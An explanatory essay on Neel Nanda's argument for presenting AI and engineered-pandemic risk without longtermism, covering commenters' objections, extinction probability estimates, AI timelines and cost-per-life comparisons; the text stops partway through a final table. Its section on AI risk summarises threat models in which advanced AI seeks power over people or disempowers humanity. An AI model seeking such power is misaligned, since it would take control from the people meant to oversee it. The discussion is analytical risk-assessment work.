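# Neel Nanda's "Holy Shit, X-Risk": the case for presenting AI risk without longtermism

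## What Nanda argued, and whether his conclusion follows

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good. Its members donate to and work on global health, farm animal welfare and reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Many newcomers learn these ideas through an introductory fellowship, a course of about eight weeks with readings and group discussions. In early 2022, these courses spent a week on longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority, and EA members often used it to introduce existential risk.

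In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that the case for reducing existential risk doesn't need longtermism. He thought that AI or engineered disease could plausibly kill everyone within his lifetime, and that nobody needs a theory about the moral weight of unborn generations to find that alarming.

The philosophy came first partly because moral philosophers founded the movement. Nanda added in the comments that most people who wrote pitches and designed curricula were longtermists. But the philosophy also contributes a substantive argument. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued for strong longtermism (the view that protecting future generations should be the foremost moral priority) on the grounds that future people count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are people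 alive today. He granted that people alive today have some extra claim on us, through relationships and debts of gratitude.

The astronomical waste argument, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes this quantitative. Suppose 10²⁰ people will live if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion then saves 10¹¹ lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people now alive. For anyone who accepts this calculation, even a tiny reduction in risk is enough to put existential risk first. The argument is strongest under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who would ever live.

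Nanda does not hold that view. At the time, he had just joined the AI company Anthropic, worked full-time on AI risk, and described himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism. He was vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. He gave people alive now somewhat more weight than near-future people and much more than distant ones, and did not really call himself a longtermist. He said these views had "basically no important implications" for what he did. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of AI models to make them safer, according to the profile *Neel Nanda* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

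### The argument in steps

Written out, Nanda's case runs as follows:

1. AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime.
2. Biological risk has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so.
3. Either claim, if true, is enough to justify "the core action relevant points of EA", by which he means chiefly working on AI or biological risk. This holds under most reasonable moral views.
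4. Both claims are weird, a newcomer is right to doubt them, and each further premise is another place to lose people.
5. So an introduction should spend its effort on the first two claims and drop the debates about future generations.

The first three steps concern what is worth doing and the last two concern persuasion, and either group could be wrong without the other being wrong. A longtermist could accept that philosophy puts newcomers off and still think it supplies the true reason. The percentages are minimums, and Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He also writes "x-risk" in his summary but "extinction" in the body of the post. Extinction is the narrower claim and is harder to defend.

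The moral premise in step 3 is that everyone dying would be terrible on nearly any moral view. Nanda does not ask listeners to act out of fear for their own lives, an appeal that came mostly from other people.

### The model pitch and its caveats

Nanda wrote his model pitch for a conversation of ten minutes or more with someone clever, interested and new to EA, and he meant it to start a discussion, not settle one. He begins with people who changed the world. Norman Borlaug bred high-yield dwarf wheat and, by Nanda's figure, probably saved over 250 million lives. Public health workers eradicated smallpox, which had killed more than 500 million people. When a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, Stanislav Petrov chose not to start a nuclear war.

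He uses these cases to advise readers to be ambitious, to be willing to act on an idea that most people reject while remembering that most weird ideas are wrong, and to look for leverage, meaning something powerful that lets one person's effort have a large effect. Most of the big levers in history were new technologies, such as agriculture, electricity, nuclear weapons and computers, and he thinks AI and synthetic biology offer much more leverage than other technologies still in their infancy. He discusses how either could cause extinction only after making this argument. Because his examples are all successes, they show that leverage exists but give little help in recognising it beforehand.

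Nanda devotes a good part of the post to caveats, and some are major concessions. He grants that killing literally everyone is hard, since Australian farmers, submarine crews and people in bunkers would all have to die. The case is much stronger, he says, for a disaster that kills almost everyone or brings civilisation down for a time. A longtermist has to care about the difference, because survivors can rebuild and have descendants. Nanda cares less, since averting a collapse already seems to him a worthy goal for a life.

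He also acknowledges an implicit premise that it can be right to spend heavily on preventing a disaster which might never have come. Expected utility theory would support this premise, since it tells people to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total, but Nanda wants to rely on something weaker. He points out that even people who reject the theory insist that bridges and planes have failure rates far below 0.1%. This comparison is a good answer to someone who dismisses small percentages. It is a worse guide to what to do next, because engineers know how to make a bridge safer and can check that they have done so, while AI safety researchers disagree about which of their own work helps.

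Nanda's concession that caused the most trouble is that a person can accept his whole argument and still reasonably think some other problem is bigger, though he would disagree. His examples are climate change, global poverty, factory farming, and progress studies (research into what drives technological and economic progress).

His last large worry is about cause neutrality, which means choosing what to work on by where one can do the most good, with no prior loyalty to a cause. Had early EA recruited with the slogan "let's fight global poverty", it might never have taken up longtermism, and a movement that recruits people to work on AI and biological risk might miss the next cause in the same way. A commenter called Caro, who had moved from development aid to climate change to AI because EA treated the best cause as an open question, pressed this point. Nanda replied that courses can teach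 people to seek the truth without teaching cause neutrality, and that he did not expect anyone to find a cause more than perhaps two to five times as important as AI or biological risk. Caro withdrew the objection too soon, because Nanda's reply depends on his 10–20% estimate. At the 1% he uses in his own pitch, AI would matter ten to twenty times less, so a rival cause would not need to be nearly as important to surpass it.

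### Earlier versions of the idea

Nanda credits Holden Karnofsky's blog series *The Most Important Century* as a partial inspiration. In it, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could make this century the decisive one for humanity. Nanda told a commenter that he would love to see someone build an introductory fellowship around the series.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already made much the same case in an interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*). He argued that reducing existential risk should be a high priority even for people who place no special value on the long-term future, because the risk of a disaster that kills billions of people now alive is alarmingly high and societies can lower it at reasonable cost. Nanda focuses almost entirely on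 the first claim and mentions the second only in passing.

Earlier still, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focused their survey of technical research on human extinction rather than the wider class of global catastrophic risks, which includes disasters that humanity would survive. They chose extinction because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. One of them later commented on Nanda's post that existential safety should be a cause independent of EA and longtermism. But in the paper they expressly declined to argue that extinction from AI is likely or that preventing it should override other ethical priorities. So they share Nanda's moral starting point but claim much less than he does.

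Two months after Nanda's post, the blogger Scott Alexander argued for nearly the same thesis in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He had read Nanda's post without absorbing it, and apologised for the accidental plagiarism. Alexander also added an appeal to self-preservation, telling readers under about fifty that AI might kill them and everyone they know.

### Does the conclusion follow?

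A commenter called Mau thought that, even if both probabilities are right, Nanda's concession about other causes reversed his conclusion. If someone can accept the two risks and still reasonably put factory farming first, the two claims show only that AI and biological risk are very important, and we need a further premise to show that they are the most important. Longtermism is the obvious candidate, so an introduction that aims to move people into this work would have a good reason to teach it.

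Nanda answered that most such disagreements are about facts. He said that people who rank AI low usually think the risk is imaginary, and that he very rarely met anyone who shared his view of both dangers and still ranked another cause higher. He argued that people will go along with most of what EA recommends if they accept the probabilities, and will reject most of it if they doubt them, even if they accept longtermism. He called moral disputes "second order" and said they can wait.

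Anthony DiGiovanni pointed out that this is a weaker claim than the one in the post's summary, where agreement on the facts is "enough". Someone can accept every number and still ask whether to work on preventing extinction or on trajectory change (improving how the long-run future goes if humanity survives).

Mau and DiGiovanni are right about the logic. As another commenter noted, a small chance of something bad happening does not imply that preventing it is the most good a person can do. That takes a comparison with other problems. Nanda offered one in reply, guessing that averting extinction from AI is perhaps a hundred times better than completely solving climate change. He also thought it more important to avert a 1% chance of a terrible outcome than the certainty of one a thousand times less bad. Multiplying probability by severity makes the first ten times worse, though Nanda allowed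 that people may reasonably reject such naive calculations. His ranking depends on these rough guesses about magnitude as well as the two claims he called sufficient, though he can make them without counting future people, which was his point.

Mau pressed him on how much it would matter to get the moral question wrong. Nanda guessed that work on milder pandemics and present-day AI problems was perhaps three to thirty times less efficient at preventing the worst disasters. Mau replied that if a week of readings has a decent chance of making someone's work ten times more valuable, that is a strong reason to keep it. Nanda agreed, at least from a longtermist point of view. He was happy for courses to keep some longtermism as long as nobody mistook it for an entry requirement.

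Ben Millwood objected to the phrase "core action relevant points of EA". He argued that many people in EA do not prioritise AI or biological risk, and that a pitch equating the movement with those two causes misdescribes it, is unfair to people who are unconvinced, and may make everyone worse at working out which causes matter most. Nanda called this a fair criticism. He said he was reacting to the pitches that longtermists were already writing, and that he would happily have them mention global health and animal welfare as well. In the post, he had said he was addressing community builders and the organisations that already put major resources into the two risks. Step 3 is close to true by definition for that audience, because they had already reached the conclusions in question, but it is false for EA as a whole, since Nanda himself lists rival causes that he considers justifiable.

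Millwood's second and more fundamental objection was about tractability, or how far extra work or money would reduce a problem. Besides an important problem, he argued, people need a good plan for bringing the 1% down. He said that people in the field disagree about whether most alignment research lowers the risk at all, and that many believe careless work in AI or biology makes things worse. Nanda, who had argued that a 1% chance of extinction with fewer than 500 people working on it was "totally sufficient", conceded the point about tractability. He then asked what argument could persuade people who already work on an important and neglected problem to switch. Millwood did not know of one, and thought some of them should stay where they were.

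### Where longtermists and neartermists part

Alexander asked whether longtermism ever reaches different conclusions in practice from thoughtful short-termism. He answered that it rarely does, and used an example to show how contrived the exceptions are. In it, one option is certain to save a billion people from poverty, and the other prevents a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so a neartermist (someone who gives priority to people and animals alive now or soon) has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war, because extinction also takes away every later generation. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and Alexander doubted that such ties come up in real life.

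MacAskill replied to Alexander that he suspected the two camps do disagree about what is best to do, and he called any present agreement fragile. Other commenters gave examples.

Refuges show the difference between longtermist and neartermist priorities most clearly. A longtermist may value a sealed shelter that would keep a few thousand people alive through the worst possible pandemic nearly as much as stopping the pandemic, since those people could repopulate the world. A neartermist would value it for the few thousand lives saved. One commenter under Alexander's post noted that, for a neartermist, a rise in deaths from 80% to 81% of humanity may be as bad as a rise from 99% to 100%. Linch, a commenter under Nanda's post, likewise expected neartermists to fund prevention and mitigation but put comparatively little into recovery from extreme disasters. Not all recovery work divides people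 this way, though. Another commenter thought that preparing to feed the world after a catastrophe was probably highly cost-effective for people alive now.

MacAskill's main example was lock-in, where engineers learn to keep AI under control and nobody dies, but whoever controls the systems uses them to make bad values permanent. He thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way. Nanda's two claims call only for a campaign against extinction, which doesn't address lock-in. One reply to MacAskill doubted that slow work on society's values would matter much if transformative AI arrives within twenty years.

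A neartermist wants humanity to get through this lifetime, but a longtermist also needs the risk to stay low afterwards. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − r)/r more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely, and leaving later risk unchanged, raises that to 1/r. The gain is exactly one century whatever r is, so if r is one in six, the expected number rises from five to six. Longtermists get their astronomical numbers only if the risk falls and stays low. One commenter under Alexander's post observed that keeping it low may call for different work, such as building international cooperation or speeding up growth to shorten the dangerous period.

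Longtermists will also accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, whereas people alive now lose out from the delay, which is why pausing AI development later became a point of dispute. MacAskill worried that if campaigners win over people who care only about the present, some would see how much a well-behaved AI could do for them personally, judge the danger small by comparison, and push for speed. A commenter under Nanda's post thought something like this had already happened when people who accepted many but not all premises of the risk argument founded DeepMind and OpenAI. The commenter called this account of their motives only "fairly compelling".

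MacAskill's general advice was to promote goals rather than means. He said that people who are told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which does nothing for the animals. Similarly, people who joined because of a near-term danger may leave if AI progress slows and the danger recedes. Without longtermism, the case also depends far more on whether Nanda's 1% and 0.1% are roughly right. One commenter under Alexander's post considered a one-in-a-thousand risk from AI over thirty years. For a longtermist, that risk still makes AI the most important problem in the world, or one of them, but this is much less clear for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year.

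## How likely are the two catastrophes?

Nanda defended each of his two probabilities in a few paragraphs, and was much surer of the one for AI.

### Nanda's grounds

Nanda sees no reason why machines should be limited to human intelligence. Evolution produced the human brain by an inefficient search, under tight limits on energy and head size at birth, so he thinks engineers can plausibly do better. If people build something much cleverer than themselves, they may end up like gorillas, which survive essentially because humans want them to.

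Cleverness alone doesn't make a machine dangerous, so he adds two claims. Engineers find it notoriously hard to specify the right objective for a system that looks for unexpected ways to achieve it. Such a system may also have reason to seek power, because power is useful for most goals. Here he cites a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and lists three properties that make power-seeking more likely:

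- advanced capabilities, meaning that the system outperforms people at some important and difficult tasks
- agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans based on models of the world
- strategic awareness, meaning that it can reason competently about what gaining or keeping power over people would do

Nanda wrote that it is "by no means obvious" that this argument holds, but he found it plausible enough for his 1% floor. His own estimate was higher, at 10–20%, and he was highly uncertain about it. He later commented that his risk figures and timelines go notably beyond the post's baseline.

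Nanda began his discussion of disease with COVID, which by his count had killed 15 million people and which the world handled badly. A virus that spread like COVID and killed 30% of those infected, as smallpox did, would have been far worse. People can also now engineer pathogens, and he thought it highly plausible that one far worse than anything natural would get out through an accident, terrorism or war. He was unsure whether any pathogen could kill everyone, but thought one that killed 99% of people might lead to extinction. He had thought about this much less than about AI, and called 0.1% a reasonable lower bound for the risk.

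These arguments describe how extinction could happen, but they don't show that the probability is 1% rather than 0.01% or 30%. The numbers are Nanda's judgement, so it matters whether people who used other methods reached roughly similar estimates.

### Other estimates for AI

Carlsmith broke the problem into steps and multiplied their probabilities. Rose Hadshar, who collected earlier estimates while writing up a forecasting tournament, lists the first four, all for the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties, and 80% that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than versions that look attractive but seek power, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth.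 The product is about 14%, and the remaining steps, from that damage to an existential catastrophe, bring it down to 5%. He later more than doubled that figure. Readers can see which steps they disagree with, but each input is still a guess, and raising the 40% to 80% would double the final risk.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and one in six from all causes combined. Like Carlsmith's figure, these estimates include outcomes in which people survive. Later writers often overlook this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, gives Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction.

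The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on mostly short-range political and economic questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

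In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without specifying a date. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer among the 1,321 people who responded was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that, depending on the wording, 37.8% to 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024 but had not yet published the results when it wrote its methods *FAQ*.

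In March 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June. The institute asked its panel of AI experts about a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked them to assume either slow progress by 2030, with AI still only a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work.

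| Who | Event caused by AI | By | Estimate | At least 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | Yes, for a broader event |
| Carlsmith, first estimate | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5% | Yes, for a broader event |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | No |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | Yes, for a broader event |
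| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% | Yes, for a slightly broader event |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% | Yes, for a much broader event |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% | Yes, for a much broader event |

The last two rows need converting to extinction probabilities before they can be compared with Nanda's 1% floor. In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction from AI was a quarter as likely as a disaster killing over 10% of people (3% against 12%). If the same ratio holds for the 2026 panel, its answers imply a roughly 2.5% chance of extinction after rapid progress and 0.5% after slow progress. This conversion is crude because the two groups are different, but it suggests that the risk could be below 1% if progress is slow.

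The superforecasters are the real exception, and part of their disagreement is about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour) arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, the minimum in Nanda's argument, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers.

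It is hard to say which group to trust more. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did best at this tended to give lower risk estimates, which favours the superforecasters. But superforecasters may just know each other's views, since their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The institute later scored 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

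Discussion doesn't guarantee agreement either. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Selection explains some of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an EA meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Low estimates have a selection problem too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. A low estimate isn't much evidence against the argument for AI risk if the person giving it has never encountered that argument.

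The highest figures come from people close to the subject. At a summit on existential risk in February 2026, the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two individual estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures reflect how worried some insiders are, but people whose estimates make the news are a poor sample of the field.

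### Estimates for disease

Nanda's 0.1% floor for disease has weaker support. Ord gave engineered pathogens 3.3% over a century, well above the floor, though his estimate is again for existential catastrophe. The tournament's biorisk experts put extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, ten times Nanda's floor, while the superforecasters put it at 0.01%, a tenth of the floor. The expert group had only 14 people in the first survey round, and the institute had recruited some of them because they studied catastrophic risks. Metaculus's March 2026 figures leave about two percentage points for everything other than AI, so its estimate for disease can be no higher than that.

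The superforecasters did take a lesser disaster seriously, giving a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100. That toll would be more than fifty times the one Nanda gave for COVID. Since he cares less than a longtermist about whether anyone survives, this estimate gives some support to his practical conclusion. But his claim was about extinction, and a reader who trusts the superforecasters should reject that claim.

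### Will human-level AI come in time?

Nanda's AI estimate depends on very capable systems arriving within his lifetime. He thought there was a good chance that language models would reach human level as developers made them bigger. He also relied on forecasts that compare the computing power used to train AI with that of biological brains, which he found fairly convincing as an upper bound on how long it would take. He argued that researchers would have time to find another approach if the current one failed, because the field was less than 70 years old and each paradigm lasts 10 to 30 years.

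Progress since 2022 has strengthened this part of his case. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours in April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In early May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

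Forecasters still expect the rest of the economy to take much longer. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, within the lifetime of most people who were young adults when Nanda wrote.

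The same panel's forecasts for software may be too slow. Its experts expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but the Mythos preview had nearly reached that before the survey closed in May.

Sceptics reply that progress will stall before it becomes dangerous. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues this from economic history, in which bursts of innovation have run into diminishing returns and exponential growth has needed exponential resources. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Nanda's post argued that each small gain in intelligence might likewise require twice the resources of the last. Many problems, such as forecasting the weather, are also limited by missing measurements, which more thinking can't supply. The commenter suggested that the true risk might be one in a billion.

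Others answered that weather is an unusual case. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one person can, so a modest improvement may solve problems that no amount of extra labour could. METR's measurements up to May 2026 show no stall on software, though they can't rule out a later one. But a sceptic who puts the probability at one in a billion has to be almost certain that progress will stall, and an analogy with earlier technologies can't justify that much certainty.

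### The dispute over "even a 1% chance"

Some of Nanda's readers objected to how people use such numbers. One commenter had seen many estimates that were wrong by more than a factor of 100, and wanted a solid reason before paying attention to a 1% chance. Another, Kirsten, wrote that when people say "even if there's a 1% chance" without offering evidence, she has no reason to believe the chance is 1% rather than 0.001%.

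The commenter JackM thought the specific numbers were irrelevant, because leading researchers had argued that disaster was a real possibility and critics should answer those arguments. This reasoning works better for a longtermist than for Nanda. If the stakes are astronomical, almost any non-negligible probability is enough, but Nanda told JackM that he needed 1% or 0.1% and was much more sceptical of arguments from probabilities like one in ten billion.

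Nanda pointed out that estimates can be badly wrong in both directions, so the possibility of error alone doesn't favour doing nothing. But he granted that it is easy to come up with plausible but wrong ideas at the 1% level, and that people should therefore lean somewhat towards inaction. He asked Kirsten whether she objected only to people who pick 1% on a vague intuition, and not to those who act on a 1% estimate they reached through careful thought. "Exactly!" she replied, and called the second position "totally reasonable". They didn't settle whether Nanda's few paragraphs had met that standard, and estimates from other sources support his minimum estimate for AI risk better than his own argument does.

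### The risk to one's own life

Some commenters on Nanda's post illustrated the size of the risk by describing the danger to a reader's own life. One asked readers to imagine a doctor telling them they had a 10% chance of catching the next wave of COVID and a 10% chance of dying if they did. Most people would go to great lengths to avoid that 1% risk, and the commenter claimed that everyone's chance of dying in an existential catastrophe is higher. Greg_Colbourn thought that for most people this risk probably exceeded all their other risks of death over the next few decades combined, though working on existential risk might still not be the best way to live longer.

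In July 2022 a 23-year-old man in Britain, posting under a pseudonym on the EA Forum, tried to calculate his own chance of dying from AI. He took the probability of AGI arriving in each year from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra and multiplied it by 7.9%, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. He took his chance of dying from anything else from UK life tables. Over 30 years this gave 3.7% for AI and 5.3% for natural causes, so if he died young, the chance that AI would be the cause was 3.7/9.0, or 41%. No single natural cause accounts for more than about a quarter of deaths, which would be roughly 1.3% over the same period, so he concluded that AI was the most likely cause of death for him if he died young.

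The 41% sounds more alarming than the 3.7% because it assumes that Nanda dies within 30 years, which is unlikely on his own figures, as he acknowledged. Over a long enough period, the chance of dying naturally approaches 100%, while the chance of dying from AI never rises above 7.9%. He also warned that his inputs were probably too high, since almost nobody outside EA had analysed the question seriously. His own guesses were even higher, however.

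Commenters found further problems:

- **Disempowerment.** Carlsmith's 7.9% includes futures in which AI takes control and people survive, and the calculation counts all of them as deaths.
- **Double counting.** A commenter on LessWrong noticed that the spreadsheet let AI kill people who had already died of something else. Correcting this lowered the ratio only a little.
- **Error bounds.** If the AI figure could be ten times too high or too low, its share of early deaths could be anywhere from about 6% to 87%. The author replied that life tables also assume that nothing much changes, and that an uncertain number isn't biased in either direction. He was right that a person can still act on a best guess, but 41% is far too precise for this one.
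- **Other disasters.** The author had assumed that nuclear war, pandemics and the rest were negligible. One commenter put the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia at 0.39%, with even odds that a given Briton would die in it. Over 30 years that comes to about 5.7%, which would cut AI's share of early deaths to a quarter and make nuclear war the likelier killer. The author called his assumption suspect and added a warning to the post.

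The commenter who found the spreadsheet error also doubted that the statistic should motivate anyone. The commenter argued that young people who die are more likely to have been hit by a bus than to have had Alzheimer's disease, but that this is no reason for a young person to worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's, unless they place no value on life after 2052. Nanda replied that an early death takes away many more years than a late one, and that he had only wanted to make the danger feel real to people who think of AI risk as a concern for distant generations.

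He didn't think self-interest was enough to justify working on AI safety or climate change, because one person has so little effect on the outcome. Greg_Colbourn guessed that an individual's share in solving AI safety was between one in a thousand and one in ten million. Even at one in a thousand, removing that share of a 3.7% risk lowers a person's own chance of dying by about one in 27,000. Someone worried about COVID can remove most of a 1% risk by staying at home, but AI safety work almost entirely benefits other people.

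## Is reducing the risk worth it for people alive now?

A 1% chance of extinction is a reason to work on AI only if the work lowers that chance. Nanda had conceded this to Ben Millwood, and JackM made the same point. JackM thought AI safety should be a top priority, but said that people may dismiss it because they doubt that even large resources would reduce the risk much, however high it is.

Nanda guessed that the movement's combined effort could cut the risk by about a tenth. If the risk is 1%, his lower bound, that is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which would save 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation. He called the one-tenth figure a personal guess and gave no evidence for it, but the case for people alive now depends on some estimate of how much the effort reduces the risk.

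### One person's chance of making a difference

Critics sometimes call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, meaning a demand for action based on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. A common answer is that the risk isn't tiny. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* compares a 10% chance of extinction to the chance of finding free ice cream at a library that gives it out one day a week. Someone who doesn't remember which day that is can sensibly drop in to check.

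Derek Shiller, a commenter on Nanda's post, replied that the relevant probability is instead the chance that one person's efforts make a difference, which is vastly lower and possibly "bordering on mugging territory". Humanity either survives or doesn't, so a person's work saves lives only if humanity would have died out without it. Someone working on climate change, by contrast, can prevent a little of the damage.

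Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, supports Shiller's point with a thought experiment. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

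Lukas Finnveden answered Shiller that elections are also all or nothing, yet people campaign and vote in them. Nanda added that someone who stops buying chicken will usually not change how many chickens a company raises, but will occasionally cause a large cut, so the average effect is still worth having.

Building safety is a closer comparison. Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", points out that people routinely act against risks of one in a million. Buildings collapse perhaps once per million years of use, or less, and a single careful inspection lowers that rate only slightly, but nobody considers inspecting them a case of Pascal's mugging.

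Nanda's guess implies that an AI safety worker's chance of preventing extinction is close to Lewis's figure of one in a million. If 10,000 people together remove a tenth of a 1% risk, or 0.1 percentage points, each has on average a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction. If they remove a tenth of the 10–20% risk that Nanda estimates, each has on average a chance of one to two in a million. These probabilities are small, but Lewis's inspectors work with smaller ones.

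They are also very uncertain. Nanda once did the calculation with numbers he admitted making up, assuming a risk of one in 1,000, a one in a million chance that each extra person averts it, and 10 billion lives at stake. That gives ten lives per person, which a donor could match by giving $45,000 to a malaria charity that saves a life for $4,500. His guess about removing a tenth of a 1% risk gives 800 lives per person, equivalent to $3.6 million in malaria donations.

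Shiller was right about which probability matters, but it is probably too large for the argument to be dismissed as a Pascal's mugging. Thornley agrees, arguing that almost anyone is within about four degrees of separation of the presidents and heads of AI companies who will make the big decisions. The comparison with voting is weakened, though, by the fact that voters know which candidate their vote helps, whereas some AI safety work may raise the risk, as Millwood pointed out.

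### What it costs to save a life

To compare this work with other charities, divide the money spent by the number of lives it saves in expectation:

cost per life = spending ÷ (people alive × reduction in the probability of extinction)

One commenter on Nanda's post supposed that $100 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Counting seven generations of 8 billion people, the commenter estimated a cost of about $1,780 per life saved, compared with roughly $4,500 for malaria prevention. The commenter considered these figures roughly similar, given how uncertain the first one was, and saw no clear case for switching careers.

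But six of those seven generations haven't been born. Counting only people alive now, the cost is $12,500 per life, nearly three times the malaria figure. The 0.1-point reduction would have to cost less than $36 billion to save lives more cheaply than malaria prevention. Thomas Kwa replied that his best estimate of the cost was under $10 billion, which gives less than $1,250 per life.

Scott Alexander had done much the same calculation in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He estimated that cutting the chance of apocalypse by one in a million is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through the best global health charities. He doubted that longtermists would ever ask for $30 million for so small a reduction, because nobody can reliably calculate such small changes and the money could probably achieve much more.

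Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, found this too confident. Linch had proposed a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point reduction in existential risk. Alexander's break-even price for the same reduction is $3 billion, only three times the upper end of that range, and estimates this rough could easily be wrong by that much.

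Lifland then made his own estimates, again counting only people alive now. For AI, he used an older estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years and that the 1% was a relative reduction. With Ord's 10% as the starting risk, $3 billion buys a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or $375 per life.

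That result depends on the 10% figure, which includes catastrophes that people survive. With Nanda's 1% floor, the cost rises to $3,750, which is only slightly better than malaria prevention. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it rises to about $9,900.

The estimate for disease is less reliable. Lifland started from a paper that put the cost of removing 1% of the risk at $250 billion. With a 3% chance of extinction this century, that comes to about $104,000 per life, 23 times the cost of saving a life by preventing malaria. He lowered the cost a hundredfold, to about $1,000, because the paper called its figure conservative and because the work would also prevent smaller pandemics. With Nanda's 0.1% chance of extinction, the lowered figure rises to $30,000. This overstates the cost, because the benefit from preventing smaller pandemics doesn't shrink with the chance of extinction.

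| Estimate | Assumption | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention | None about extinction | $4,500 |
| Commenter on Nanda's post | $100 billion cuts risk by 0.1 points | $12,500 |
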